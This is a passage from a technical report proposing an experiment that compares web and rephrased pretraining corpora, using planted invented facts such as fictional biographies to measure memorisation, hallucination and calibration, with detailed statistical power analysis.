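The PleIAs team could fill part of the gap with models it has already trained. The software that graded its open-ended tests sorted answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted, but the paper reports only the correct ones. Publishing the other two counts would show whether the SYNTH model made fewer errors than the matched web models or just answered more questions correctly. The team could also run the precision test on the web models, although the 600 unfamiliar subjects would be familiar to the FineWiki model, which trained on English Wikipedia.

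## How would the paired corpora and planted facts be built?

The proposed design would use the same source documents for the web and rephrased text, plant facts at known frequencies, and count false statements. It combines published methods, but no published comparison of web and rephrased text appears to have done all three.

The design varies the wording of a fact separately from the text around it. The training runs differ only in their background corpus. Every run contains the same planted facts, some in a fixed wording and others in varied wordings.

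### Three backgrounds from one pool

Suppose each run trains on 100 billion tokens. The experimenters draw a random sample of 25 billion tokens from a large pool of filtered, deduplicated web documents, and all three arms share this sample.

| Arm | Background corpus |
|---|---|
| Repeated | The shared documents, four times each |
| Rephrased | The shared documents, twice each, and 50 billion tokens of rewrites of them |
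| Fresh | The shared documents, once each, and 75 billion tokens of other documents from the pool |

Four passes is a reasonable limit for the repeated arm. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that repeating a corpus up to four times is almost as good as training on fresh text. The rephrased arm mixes originals and rewrites equally, following Maini and colleagues and Niklaus and colleagues. All arms need the same architecture, tokenizer, learning-rate schedule and batch size. Lee and colleagues found that batch size affects how much paraphrases help.

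Rewrites are often shorter than their originals. If they average 80% of the original length, filling 50 billion tokens takes 2.5 rewrites per document instead of two. The experimenters should generate the extra rewrites rather than repeat existing ones, and report how many each document received. Fixing the number of rewrites instead would make the corpus smaller, so the arms would differ in length of training.

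Each pair of arms answers a different question:

- **Repeated and rephrased:** What happens when rewrites replace half of the repeats? This is the main comparison, because both arms draw on the same documents. It covers everything the generator does to them, including omissions, errors and additions.
- **Repeated and fresh:** What does a model lose by training repeatedly on fewer documents?
- **Rephrased and fresh:** Would a developer do better to rephrase existing text or to find more of it?

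A study with only the rephrased and fresh arms couldn't distinguish the effect of rewording from the effect of having less varied content. Suppose the models answer 50% of factual questions correctly in the fresh arm, 47% in the rephrased arm and 42% in the repeated arm. Without the repeated arm, rephrasing seems to cost 3 percentage points. With it, the difference splits into two parts:

rephrased − fresh = (rephrased − repeated) + (repeated − fresh)

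−3 = 5 − 8

Rewriting the documents gained 5 points over repeating them, but relying on a quarter as many documents cost 8.

Several studies have already used three arms like these. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) trained models with 400 million to 2 billion parameters. One arm repeated a small web corpus, one added rewrites of that corpus, and one used unique web text. At the two larger sizes, the models trained with rewrites scored higher than those trained on unique text, though Yu and Xiong warn that this comparison is not "apples-to-apples". They also report a recovery ratio, the share of the gap between repeated and unique text that the rewrites close. In the example above, it is 5/8, or 63%.

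*Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a later account of Yang and colleagues' experiments, gives a ratio of 58% for a model with 6 billion parameters. The ratio becomes misleading when the gap between repeated text and the full corpus is small, so differences in percentage points are safer. In *BeyondWeb*, average accuracy was 45.5% with repeated web text, 46.2% with the full web corpus and 50.4% with synthetic text, which gives a ratio of 700% (4.9 points divided by 0.7). These studies report benchmark scores, not counts of false statements.

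### Assigning frequency and form

The experimenters randomly assign each planted fact a frequency of 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 exposures. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) used these levels in *Hubble*, where they planted text in the training data of a suite of open models. They chose the levels after early tests showed that this range produced weak to strong memorisation. Facts with no exposures show how well a model does by guessing.

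Each fact with at least one exposure also gets one of three forms at random:

- **Fixed wording:** identical copies of one source passage.
- **Checked rewordings:** a different rewrite for each exposure, all confirmed to state the facts correctly.
- **Unchecked output:** a different rewrite for each exposure, exactly as the generator wrote it.

Combining five exposure frequencies with three forms, and adding a condition with no exposures, gives 16 conditions. The rewrites should come from the same generator that rewrote the background corpus. A fact shown once has only one wording, so at that frequency the forms differ only in whether the passage is the original or a rewrite.

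Every fact keeps the same frequency, form and passages across the three arms of a set, so any difference between arms in how well the models know the planted facts must come from the background text or from chance. The experimenters draw a new assignment of facts to conditions for each new training seed, so an unusually easy fact doesn't always end up in the same condition.

Random assignment works better when the facts in each condition start out equally easy. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) planted book excerpts in two matched training runs, with each excerpt appearing 1 to 128 times. They first scored the excerpts with a model trained only on web text and removed those it already seemed to have learned. They then balanced the frequency groups by how predictable the excerpts were to that model. The experimenters could similarly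 sort planted facts by the probability a web-trained model assigns to the right answers, then randomise within groups of facts with similar probabilities.

High-frequency facts take up most of the planted text. Planting one fact at each frequency, in a single form, requires 341 passages, and 256 of them state the most frequent fact. Wei and colleagues therefore used fewer examples at higher frequencies. For every example with 256 exposures, they had about 10 with one exposure and 28 with none.

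### One biography in every condition

Here is an invented source passage about an invented person:

> The little press in room two of the river museum belonged to Melvane Orrisk, a bookbinder born in Tampere in 1884 who kept a workshop in Porto. We're shut on Mondays!

The passage contains four planted facts about Orrisk: a trade, a birthplace, a birth year and the city of the workshop. The experimenters draw each independently from a list, so neither the name nor the other facts help a model guess it. Wei and colleagues instead chose names, birthplaces and universities to suit each person's nationality. This made the biographies more realistic, but models that had not trained on them could sometimes guess a nationality from a name.

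| Condition | What the training text contains about Orrisk |
|---|---|
| No exposures | Nothing |
| 1 exposure, fixed wording | The museum passage, once |
| 16 exposures, fixed wording | The museum passage, sixteen times |
| 16 exposures, checked rewordings | Sixteen different passages, such as "Melvane Orrisk, born in Tampere in 1884, was a bookbinder with a workshop in Porto." |
| 16 exposures, unchecked output | Sixteen different passages, such as "Melvane Orrisk (born 1848) was a Finnish bookbinder who worked in Porto." |

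The other frequencies work the same way. The unchecked example gets the birth year wrong, leaves out Tampere and adds a nationality that isn't in the source passage. If Orrisk gets this condition, the same sixteen passages appear in all three arms, and only the surrounding documents differ.

### Separating wording from error

Fixed wording and checked rewordings both state the facts correctly each time, so comparing them at the same frequency shows the effect of varied wording. Comparing checked rewordings with the generator's unchecked output shows the effect of its mistakes.

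The effects of omissions and false statements can also be separated. Suppose Orrisk's birthplace is right in 12 of the 16 unchecked passages and missing from the other four, so the model has had 12 exposures to it. If models give the correct birthplace 30% of the time after 4 checked exposures and 50% after 16, a straight line on a logarithmic scale of exposures predicts about 46% after 12. If models also average 46% on birthplaces that are right in 12 unchecked passages and missing from four, omissions only reduce the exposure count.

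For another person, the birthplace might be right in 12 passages, missing from three and wrong in one, which gives Turku. If accuracy on such birthplaces is well below 46%, the contradiction has lowered it further. The record of what each passage states also helps to explain wrong answers. A model that answers "Turku" has probably learned the generator's mistake, while one that answers "Lisbon" has given a birthplace that appears in no passage.

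The generator doesn't make its mistakes at random, which weakens this comparison. It may get unusual place names wrong more often, and these may also be harder to learn. Passages that pass the checks may also be plainer than those that fail. To avoid both problems, the experimenters could take checked rewordings of some extra facts and replace the right value with a wrong one in randomly chosen passages. The edited and unedited passages would then differ only in the error.

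### Families with different monofact shares

Testing Kalai and Vempala's calibration bound requires groups of facts with different monofact shares. The biographies are unsuitable because they break the bound's assumptions. Each passage states several facts, and the experimenters fix the exposure counts.

The experimenters could therefore add separate families of simple facts, such as which keeper ran which lighthouse. For each family, they invent a pool of N facts, draw from it 10,000 times with equal chances and replacement, and write one passage per draw. The expected share of passages whose fact occurs only once is

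(1 − 1/N)^9,999 ≈ e^(−10,000/N)

A larger pool means fewer repeated draws and a higher monofact share.

| Pool size (N) | Copies of each passage | Monofact share, counting every exposure | Monofact share, counting source passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,300 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 14,400 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 95,000 | 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 14,400 | 4 identical | 0% | 50% |
| 14,400 | 1 original and 3 rewordings | 0% | 50% |

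Drawing facts with equal probability fits the theorem's regularity assumption better than the uneven distribution that Miao and Kearns used. The experimenters also know the whole pool of facts, so they can calculate the missing mass exactly instead of estimating it.

The last two families test whether rewrites count as new evidence. If hallucination depends on the number of exposures, it should be much lower in both than in the single-copy family with the same pool size. If it depends on the number of sources, it should be about the same in all three. Comparing the last two families shows whether rewording adds anything to plain repetition.

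To keep the subject matter from affecting the result, the experimenters should swap the kinds of fact between families when they change the training seed. For example, facts about lighthouse keepers might have a monofact share of 10% in one set of runs and 90% in the next.

This test could fail if the models are too small or the facts too rare. A model that retains almost nothing after one exposure in 100 billion tokens will invent keepers at a high rate in every family, whatever the monofact share. In that case, the experimenters could briefly continue training the finished models on text with a larger share of these passages.

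### Inserting the passages

Wei and colleagues made each planted passage look like an ordinary document. The model trains on fixed-length sequences of several documents separated by markers. The researchers chose a gap between two documents at random, inserted the passage with markers around it, and trimmed the sequence back to its original length. They never split a passage across two sequences or put more than one in the same sequence. The rest of the training text stayed in almost the same order as in the matching run without planted text.

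Their planted text totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller, 100-billion-token corpus, and was spread over 1.67% of the training sequences. They kept the amount small because earlier work had found that models can become noticeably worse when repeated text makes up more than 3% of a corpus.

The three-arm design needs a few additional rules:

- **Insert last.** The experimenters should add the planted passages after repeating and rephrasing the background. Otherwise, a fact with 16 exposures would have 64 in the repeated arm.
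- **Use exact counts.** Gaber and colleagues inserted each fact at random with a fixed probability. Facts with a target of 20 exposures received 20.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. With a target of one, this method would leave out about 37% of the facts and include another 26% more than once. Scheduling every insertion in advance avoids the problem.
- **Use the same schedule in every arm.** A fact with 16 exposures could appear once, at a random point, in each sixteenth of the run. Timing matters because Wei and colleagues' models forgot passages they had seen only early in training. Facts with a single exposure therefore need the same mix of early and late positions in every form.

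### Removing accidental matches

A planted fact has a known frequency only if the rest of the corpus doesn't mention it. Wei and colleagues built a searchable index of their corpus to find text that matched the planted passages. They searched for passages of up to 40 tokens in full. For longer passages, they searched for overlapping stretches half as long as the passage, so an 80-token passage gave 40-token stretches starting every 20 tokens. They removed 7,540 matching documents, less than 0.002% of the corpus. They dropped planted texts of 10 tokens or fewer instead of removing the matching documents, because a short string can match many unrelated documents.

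An exact match for a newly invented biography is unlikely, but the subject's name may already belong to a real person or company. Gaber and colleagues compared entities with made-up names to people given common first names and surnames. Before any exposure to either group, a model correctly answered 34% of four-choice questions about the entities and 60% of those about the people. They suspect that the training text contained information about real people with the same names, or that the questions were poor. The experimenters should search the web pool for every invented name and replace any they find. If they remove a web document from one arm, they must also remove it and its rewrites from the others.

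Planted passages can also overlap with each other. Wei and colleagues planted a language test called ELLie, in which many items share a first sentence and differ in the question that follows. Their deduplication check missed this overlap, so related items were planted at different frequencies. Models trained on the planted text then correctly answered more than half of the items that were meant to be unseen, while models trained without it scored near zero. To avoid this problem, no two biographies should share an invented name, and every passage about a given person should belong to the same condition.

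### Checking the rewordings and auditing the errors

To make paraphrased biographies, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite each original biography until they had one accepted version for each time it needed to appear. A program searched each rewrite for every attribute in the original and accepted the rewrite only if it found them all.

This check takes little compute and catches most omissions, but it accepts some false rewrites. "Melvane Orrisk, born in Porto in 1884, was a bookbinder with a workshop in Tampere" contains every attribute but gets two of them wrong. The check also misses additions such as "Finnish", and it rejects a correct rewrite that spells out the year in words.

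As a second check, a language model could read only the rewrite and answer a question about each attribute. Yu and Xiong trained a small model to judge whether a rewrite was faithful to its source, and it was 95% accurate when measured against a larger model's labels. A model with that accuracy would misjudge about 13 of 256 rewrites, so people should review a sample, especially of rewrites for which the two checks give different results.

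The experimenters can use the same tools to audit the unchecked output without removing anything from it. For each passage, they record whether each attribute's value is right, wrong or missing, and list any added claims. They should publish this record with the corpus so that others can recalculate the exposure counts.

The audit should also cover a sample of rewrites from the background corpus. A generator may rewrite a short, tidy biography better than a real web page, and Wang and colleagues found that rewrites lost more facts from articles that contained many. If the generator makes more mistakes on the background than on the planted passages, results on the planted facts will understate the effect of its errors. Varying the length and detail of the source passages would reduce this problem.

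### Could the generator's own knowledge explain the results?

The generator has no information about Orrisk beyond the source passage, so its own knowledge can't directly help a model answer questions about planted facts. But if the generator adds true facts, corrects mistakes or explains things more clearly when it rephrases the background text, the model trained on that text might become better in general and perhaps learn planted facts more easily.

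Yu and Xiong tried to prevent additions by rewarding their generators for staying close to the source. A plain rewrite had to be similar in meaning to the source, keep its structure and be at most 1.25 times as long. For question-and-answer and other new formats, they used the trained judge instead. These rules discourage long additions, but a similarity score could easily miss a single changed date, such as 1848 for 1884.

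Yang and colleagues avoided outside knowledge by training their generator only on the corpus it would later expand. They found pairs of related documents and trained a model to write one document of each pair from the other. In many of its outputs, the model took an idea from the source and wrote something new about it rather than paraphrasing. The method is unsuitable for the rephrased arm because the generated text may contain claims that aren't in any document in the corpus.

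A more practical check is to repeat the rephrased arm with a larger generator, as in Niklaus and colleagues' comparison of generator sizes. Their largest trained model, with 6.2 billion parameters, averaged 16.85 across benchmarks with rewrites from a 1-billion-parameter generator and 16.69 with rewrites from a 27-billion-parameter one. The similar scores are encouraging, but they cover mathematics and reading comprehension as well as factual knowledge, so the check needs separate results for facts.

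### Would the planted text stand out?

A model might learn planted facts unusually well if the passages containing them look different from the surrounding text. *FictionalQA* (2025) addresses this with documents about invented events in a range of realistic web styles, which look less artificial than templated sentences. Gaber and colleagues wrote their facts into blog posts, news items, advertisements and forum replies. The source passages in this design should have a similar mix of styles.

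A checked rewording fits in better with the rephrased arm than with the other two, because the same generator wrote half of the rephrased arm's text. If models in that arm learn reworded facts better, the reason could be the familiar style rather than the varied wording. To test this, the experimenters could repeat one checked rewording, instead of the original passage, for some of the fixed-wording facts. These facts would have the generator's style without any variety in wording.

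Models can also become familiar with a style without learning the facts. Wei and colleagues found that models trained on their planted biographies gave a higher probability to similar biographies they had never seen. The experimenters should therefore compare the probability of the right answer with the probabilities of plausible wrong answers in the same sentence, and use facts that never appeared in training as a baseline.

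### Do models learn invented facts as they learn real ones?

Real facts are usually connected to other facts. A real bookbinder might appear in exhibition catalogues, local histories and pages about former apprentices, all of which could help a model learn the person's birthplace, but Orrisk appears only in the planted passages. Invented names also split into unusual combinations of tokens, which may make them easier or harder to learn than common names.

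*Learned, Then Lost* (2026) directly compares invented and real text, using pairs of runs that share a training seed and differ in a single 194-token passage, with eight seeds for each of four conditions. The main comparison is between two well-written passages, one invented and one based on real sources. But the invented passage was also the false one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being invented from the effect of being false. It also measured changes in the model's parameters and prediction error, not whether the model could recall the facts.

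The three-arm design could include real facts too recent to appear in the web pool or the generator's training data. Wei and colleagues did this for some of their planted passages, using Wikipedia articles about events after their corpus's cutoff date. If accuracy rises with frequency in the same way for recent real facts and invented facts, the results for invented facts are more likely to apply to real ones. The experimenters could also invent a few people connected to Orrisk, such as apprentices and customers, and test whether these connections help.

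The comparison between arms could still be valid even if real facts are easier to learn than planted ones in all three arms. It would be misleading if rephrasing the background text helped models learn one kind of fact more than the other. The recent real facts would help detect this.

### Could the planted facts affect one another?

Putting all 16 conditions in each run saves a lot of computation, but it assumes that facts in one condition don't change how a model learns facts in another. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) defines experiments that share a pretraining run as independent if including one doesn't change the result of another, and proposes testing for this before the main run by continuing to train an existing model. Wei and colleagues checked for interference after training their main models. They trained three smaller models, each with only one of their three types of planted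 text, and found that each behaved like the model trained on all three. Their check compared whole groups of passages, so it could have missed effects between individual facts.

The different forms could interfere with each other more seriously. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), models trained on facts written only as plain statements could not produce them when given list-style prompts. When 5% of the target facts were written as requests, accuracy on other facts, still written only as statements, rose from 0% to 38.1%, and with 20% it reached 74.4%. Paraphrasing 5% of the facts as ordinary statements instead raised accuracy to only 0.3%.

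If the checked rewordings of planted facts included questions and answers, they could also help a model retrieve the fixed-wording facts, and comparing the forms would then understate the benefit of rewording. The planted rewordings should therefore all be plain statements, even if the background rewrites include questions and answers. Any improvement in answering questions about fixed-wording facts in the rephrased arm would then come from the background, which is one of the effects the experiment is meant to measure.

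Before the main runs, the experimenters could continue training one copy of a small existing model on all the planted facts, and train other copies on only one form each. If accuracy on fixed-wording facts changes when the other forms are present, those facts need their own runs.

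## What should be measured, and how many facts and runs are needed?

After training, the experimenters test every model on every planted fact. They must score wrong answers separately from refusals to answer and decide in advance how large a difference between arms would matter.

### Scoring five replies

Suppose a test covers the birthplaces of Melvane Orrisk and four other invented people. Because every birthplace comes from one list of cities, the experimenters can compute the probability the model gives each city on the list and scale these probabilities to add up to 100%.

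| Person | Correct city | Model's reply | Probability of the city it named | Probability of the correct city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melvane Orrisk | Tampere | Tampere | 70% | 70% |
| Dorvic Hanselt | Ghent | Ghent | 50% | 50% |
| Ysaline Corradt | Turin | Porto | 60% | 20% |
| Pell Umbreck | Malmö | Lisbon | 40% | 10% |
| Tavia Rosmund | Cork | "It is not known" | None | 5% |

If C is the number of correct answers, F the number of false ones, A the number of abstentions and N the number of questions, five of the measures are simple:

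| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | Average over all questions | 31% |
| Free-response accuracy | C / N | 2/5 = 40% |
| False answers among all questions | F / N | 2/5 = 40% |
| False answers among attempted questions | F / (C + F) | 2/4 = 50% |
| Abstention | A / N | 1/5 = 20% |

For calibration, the experimenters sort the attempted answers into groups by confidence, meaning the probability of the city the model named. They then compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

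calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the number attempted. In the example, the three answers with at least 50% confidence had an average confidence of 60%, and 67% of them were right. The remaining answer had 40% confidence and was wrong. The calibration error is therefore 3/4 × 6.7 + 1/4 × 40, or 15 percentage points. A real test would use thousands of answers and perhaps ten groups.

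False answers matter both as a share of all questions and as a share of attempted ones, because a model that often abstains can have a low first share and a high second one, much like the SYNTH model on unfamiliar subjects. Replies that neither name a city nor decline, such as a change of subject, need a separate count. For people with no exposures, any city the model names is a guess, so false answers about them are the most direct measure of how often it invents facts.

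### Prompts for base models

A base model may follow "Where was Melvane Orrisk born?" with another quiz question instead of an answer. An unfinished sentence such as "The bookbinder's shop sign gave Melvane Orrisk's birthplace as" calls for a place name. The experimenters should write several unfinished sentences for each fact, in wordings that appear in no training passage, and average the results.

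The prompts should contain no other planted facts about the person. When Wei and colleagues included most of a biography in the prompt, their 8-billion-parameter model supplied the missing detail almost every time after 16 exposures, but accuracy was much lower when the prompt contained only the name. With name-only prompts and many exposures, the model trained on paraphrased biographies did better than the one trained on exact copies. A test with long prompts could miss this benefit of rewording.

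The probability of the correct answer can reveal learning before the model answers correctly. Wei and colleagues found a difference in the probability of Wikipedia passages after four exposures, but a test of word-for-word recall showed no difference until 16. Probabilities are therefore useful for rare facts, though they don't show what the model would generate.

Multiple choice can mislead because it removes wrong answers the model might have given. Suppose Orrisk was born in Tampere, but a model assigns a probability of 30% to Lisbon, 10% to Tampere and less to every other city. If the options are Tampere, Turku, Ghent and Cork, the model correctly picks Tampere. In free response, it would most likely say Lisbon.

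Lettered options cause another problem for small models. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each. The models averaged 26% on MMLU when they had to choose a letter, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. They scored 37% on the same questions when the test compared the probabilities of the written-out answers. A 13-billion-parameter model began to do better with letters only after about 800 billion tokens. With a budget of 100 billion tokens, a lettered test could show no difference between arms even if the models had learned different amounts.

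### Tuning every arm in the same way

The experimenters should also test tuned copies of the base models, because base models rarely abstain and most people use tuned models. They would tune a copy of every base model on the same small set of conversations, with the same settings. The set should include some unanswerable questions, with replies saying that they can't be answered, but none of the planted facts. Tuning only some of the arms, as in *It's All Training*, would add another difference between the arms.

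The tuned results should supplement the base results, because even identical tuning may suit one arm better. A model that has read many rephrased questions and answers may adapt to conversations more quickly. A gap that appears only after tuning could reflect this familiarity, or a difference in how often the models decline to answer, rather than how many facts they learned in pretraining.

Tuning also adds random variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that accuracy varied by 7.7 points across three fine-tuning runs that differed only in their seed, and that the share of replies without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. Comparing seeds undermined five conclusions the researchers had already written down. These figures come from one model family and one set-up, but they are a good reason to tune each base model several times and average the results before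 comparing arms.

### When does a finding survive?

The experimenters should define survival before they see the results, since almost any two curves look similar to someone who hopes they are. For the frequency finding, they could fit each arm's accuracy p at n exposures with

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b log₄ n

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, and the slope b is how much this rises when exposures increase fourfold. The table gives invented results for the repeated arm, which has the web background, and two possible results for the rephrased arm.

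| Exposures | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web background | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Rephrased, shifted curve | 16% | 37% | 63% | 84% | 94% |
| Rephrased, changed shape | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 80% |

There are three possible verdicts:

- **The finding survives unchanged** if the rephrased arm has the same slope and the same accuracy at each frequency.
- **It survives with a shift** if the slope stays the same but each exposure counts as k exposures would in web text. In the shifted row, k is 2, so four exposures in the rephrased arm teach as much as eight in the web arm.
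- **It doesn't survive in its original form** if the curve changes shape, so that no single k fits. In the last row, rare facts gain and common facts lose, although accuracy at 16 exposures is identical.

These verdicts need numerical limits. One reasonable choice is to call the position unchanged if the whole confidence interval for k lies between 0.67 and 1.5, and the slope unchanged if the interval for the ratio of slopes lies between 0.8 and 1.25. A k of 1.5 would raise accuracy from 50% to 58% on the web curve above. If the interval crosses a limit, the result is undecided.

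The monofact finding needs its own limit, such as the largest acceptable difference in false-answer rates between lighthouse families with the same source-based monofact share.

### Does rewording help as much in rephrased text?

Earlier experiments on rewording left the surrounding text alone. To find out whether their results carry over, the experimenters can compare the benefit of rewording in the two backgrounds. The difference between these benefits is the interaction:

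interaction = (rephrased background: reworded − fixed) − (web background: reworded − fixed)

"Reworded" means the checked rewordings, so errors by the generator don't affect the comparison. Suppose the models reach these accuracies at 16 exposures:

| Background | Fixed wording | Reworded | Benefit of rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 45% | 55% | 10 points |
| Rephrased | 52% | 58% | 6 points |

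The interaction is 6 − 10, or −4 points. Rewording still helps in the rephrased background, but by less, perhaps because the model has already learned from that background to retrieve facts from varied prompts.

An interaction can also appear just because accuracy can't exceed 100%. If rewording raises accuracy from 50% to 75% in one background and from 75% to 90% in the other, the interaction is −10 points. But the odds of a correct answer triple in both cases, so there is no interaction in log odds. The experimenters should choose the primary scale in advance and report results on both.

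Researchers should also choose one main test. Measuring six outcomes at each of four frequencies above a single exposure gives 24 possible interactions, and about one would be significant at the 5% level even if none were real. The main test could use free-response accuracy at the frequency where a pilot model scores closest to 50%. Researchers can correct the other tests for multiple comparisons with a method such as Holm's procedure, which the software library *evalci* (2026) applies to every pair of models it compares.

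### How many facts?

With 1,000 independent facts in a cell (one combination of background, form and frequency) and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error of the accuracy is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.016, or 1.6 points

The standard error of the difference between two such cells is √2 times that of one cell, or 2.2 points. A true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 6.3 points, to have an 80% chance of being detected at the 5% significance level. The interaction involves four cells, so its standard error is 3.2 points and the smallest detectable effect is 8.9 points, more than twice the interaction in the example.

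Using the same facts in both backgrounds improves these figures. Some facts are easy in both arms and others are hard in both, and this shared variation cancels when the experimenters subtract one arm's score from the other's for each fact. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends such paired comparisons and gives the formula

variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

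If the two arms' scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference between them. Miller also recommends scoring probabilities instead of single sampled answers where possible, because this removes the random variation from sampling. If the probabilities of correct answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their variance is 1/12, compared with 1/4 for right-or-wrong scores.

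| Comparison, with 1,000 facts per cell | Standard error | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Two cells, different facts | 2.2 points | 6.3 points |
| Interaction, different facts in all four cells | 3.2 points | 8.9 points |
| Interaction, same facts in both backgrounds | 2.2 points | 6.3 points |
| Interaction, same facts, scored by probability | 1.3 points | 3.6 points |

The last two rows assume a correlation of 0.5, which a pilot should check. Miller makes the same assumptions about probabilities in an example and calculates that 969 questions are needed to detect a 3-point difference between two models. However, that calculation uses a variance of 1/9, but the assumptions give 1/12, so about 730 questions would be enough.

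The facts must also be independent. The four facts about Orrisk share their passages, so a model that learns one of them has probably learned the others better than average. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. Several prompts about the same fact count as only one fact. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with this by resampling whole questions rather than their paraphrases.

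The simplest solution is to plant 1,000 people per condition and treat each person as one observation. At 341 passages per form, planting one person in each of the 15 conditions with exposures takes 1,023 passages. Planting 1,000 in each takes about 1.02 million passages, or roughly 51 million tokens at 50 tokens per passage. That is 0.05% of a 100-billion-token budget, a smaller share than Wei and colleagues planted.

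### Why more facts can't replace more runs

These standard errors cover only the choice of facts, not differences between training runs, which can make a model slightly better or worse at recalling everything. Testing more facts gives a more precise estimate of the gap between those two models, but it can't show whether the gap would appear again with new seeds.

Suppose training luck shifts each run's accuracy on planted facts with a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between two runs then varies by 1.4 points before any error from the choice of facts. For one cell in each arm, with the same facts and a correlation of 0.5, the total standard error is:

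| Pairs of runs | Facts per cell in each run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.1 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1.5 points |
| 1 | Unlimited | 1.4 points |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1.1 points |

Four pairs with 1,000 facts are more precise than one pair with any number of facts. Experimenters can't estimate training luck from a single pair, so they would have to take the 1 point figure from other research. If they estimate it from their own runs, they must allow for the small number of pairs, which makes the smallest detectable difference roughly 6.6 points with three pairs, 3.5 with five and 2.4 with eight.

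Published estimates for models of about this size make a standard deviation of 1 point plausible. In a 2025 instalment of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens with eight seeds and found that benchmark accuracy varied by 2 to 4 points. If these are the gaps between the best and worst of the eight runs, the standard deviations are about 0.7 to 1.4 points. The variation remained substantial when the runs used the same data order and differed only in their starting parameters. Madaan and colleagues' larger models varied less, with standard deviations of 0.45 points on TriviaQA and 0.60 on Natural Questions, another test of factual recall.

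Other estimates cover only part of the variation. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated only the last 10% of training for a 1.6-billion-parameter model, on three different sets of data, and found standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.9 points on individual benchmarks. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found that scores on the harder ARC science questions spanned 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of a single 1-billion-parameter model. Averaging several late checkpoints takes little compute and removes some of this noise, but not the differences between seeds.

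Occasionally a whole run goes wrong. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained models of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds per size. Most runs developed similarly, but a few were outliers. With one run per arm, nobody could distinguish an outlier from an effect of the training text.

None of these studies measured recall of planted facts, so a pilot should estimate directly how much it varies between runs. The interaction may vary less than overall accuracy, because fixed and reworded facts share a run, and any random effect that changes both equally cancels out. For a different kind of comparison, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that the control's average score varied by 0.5 points across three seeds, while the gain from the treatment varied only from 1.7 to 1.9. On a grammar test,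 however, the gain ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single seed could have led to the opposite conclusion.

The analysis should calculate one interaction for each matched set of runs, then test whether the average across sets differs from zero. Pooling all the answers as if they came from one model would make the result look far more certain than it is.

### How to read a null result

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that rephrasing has no effect. If the estimated interaction is 1 point with a 95% confidence interval from −5 to 7, the true effect could be zero or large enough to matter.

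To support a claim of no important difference, the experimenters must set a margin in advance and show that the interaction lies within it. With a margin of 4 points, a standard equivalence test requires the whole 90% confidence interval to fall between −4 and 4. If the true interaction is zero, the test has at least an 80% chance of passing only when the standard error is about 1.4 points or less. When answers are scored right or wrong and both backgrounds use the same facts, that takes about 2,700 facts per cell, before allowing for random variation between training runs.

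The experiment must also be able to detect an effect. If accuracy barely rises between 1 and 256 exposures, there is a problem with the models or the prompts, and the interaction will be near zero regardless of the background. The interaction will also be near zero if accuracy is close to 100% in every cell. To check for false positives, the experimenters can compare web runs with different seeds as though they were different arms. If the analysis often finds a significant difference between them, it underestimates the noise.

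An interaction within the margin would show that the background made little difference to the benefit of rewording, for the generator, prompts, model size and token budget in the experiment. Rephrased text could still reduce accuracy. If accuracy fell from 45% to 40% for fixed facts and from 55% to 50% for reworded ones, the interaction would be zero. The interaction also doesn't account for the generator's errors, because it uses only checked rewordings. If it is averaged over several frequencies, a gain for rare facts could cancel out an equal loss for common ones.

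## Which open releases come closest to the test?

The closest is Hubble, a suite of open models that Wei and colleagues released in October 2025 to study memorisation. It has facts planted at randomly assigned frequencies and matching models trained without the planted text, but it has no rephrased background text. Other releases contain rephrased text but no planted facts, or planted text but no way to compare backgrounds.

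### What Hubble contains

The core of Hubble is eight models, one for each combination of two sizes (1 and 8 billion parameters), two amounts of training data (100 and 500 billion tokens) and two versions of the training text. The standard version is ordinary web text, and the perturbed version adds the planted passages. Wei and colleagues trained 13 more models for smaller experiments: six with the passages confined to one part of training, three with a single type of planted text, two with paraphrased passages and two with different numbers of layers.

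The planted text includes book excerpts, recent Wikipedia articles, European court cases, chat logs and test questions as well as invented biographies. Planting it did no visible harm to the model's performance. The standard and perturbed models with 1 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens, both scored 40% on the harder ARC science questions.

The larger of the two token budgets spreads the same number of exposures over more text. Sixteen copies of a biography amount to one per 6 billion tokens in the smaller corpus and one per 31 billion in the larger. On nearly every test, memorisation rose more slowly in the larger corpus as the number of copies increased. This is evidence against the simplest prediction about rephrased text, that what a model remembers depends only on the number of exposures.

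But the extra 400 billion tokens were new documents, full of new facts for the model to store. The same amount of rephrased text would contain far fewer new facts, so it might dilute the planted passages less, but none of Hubble's runs tests this.

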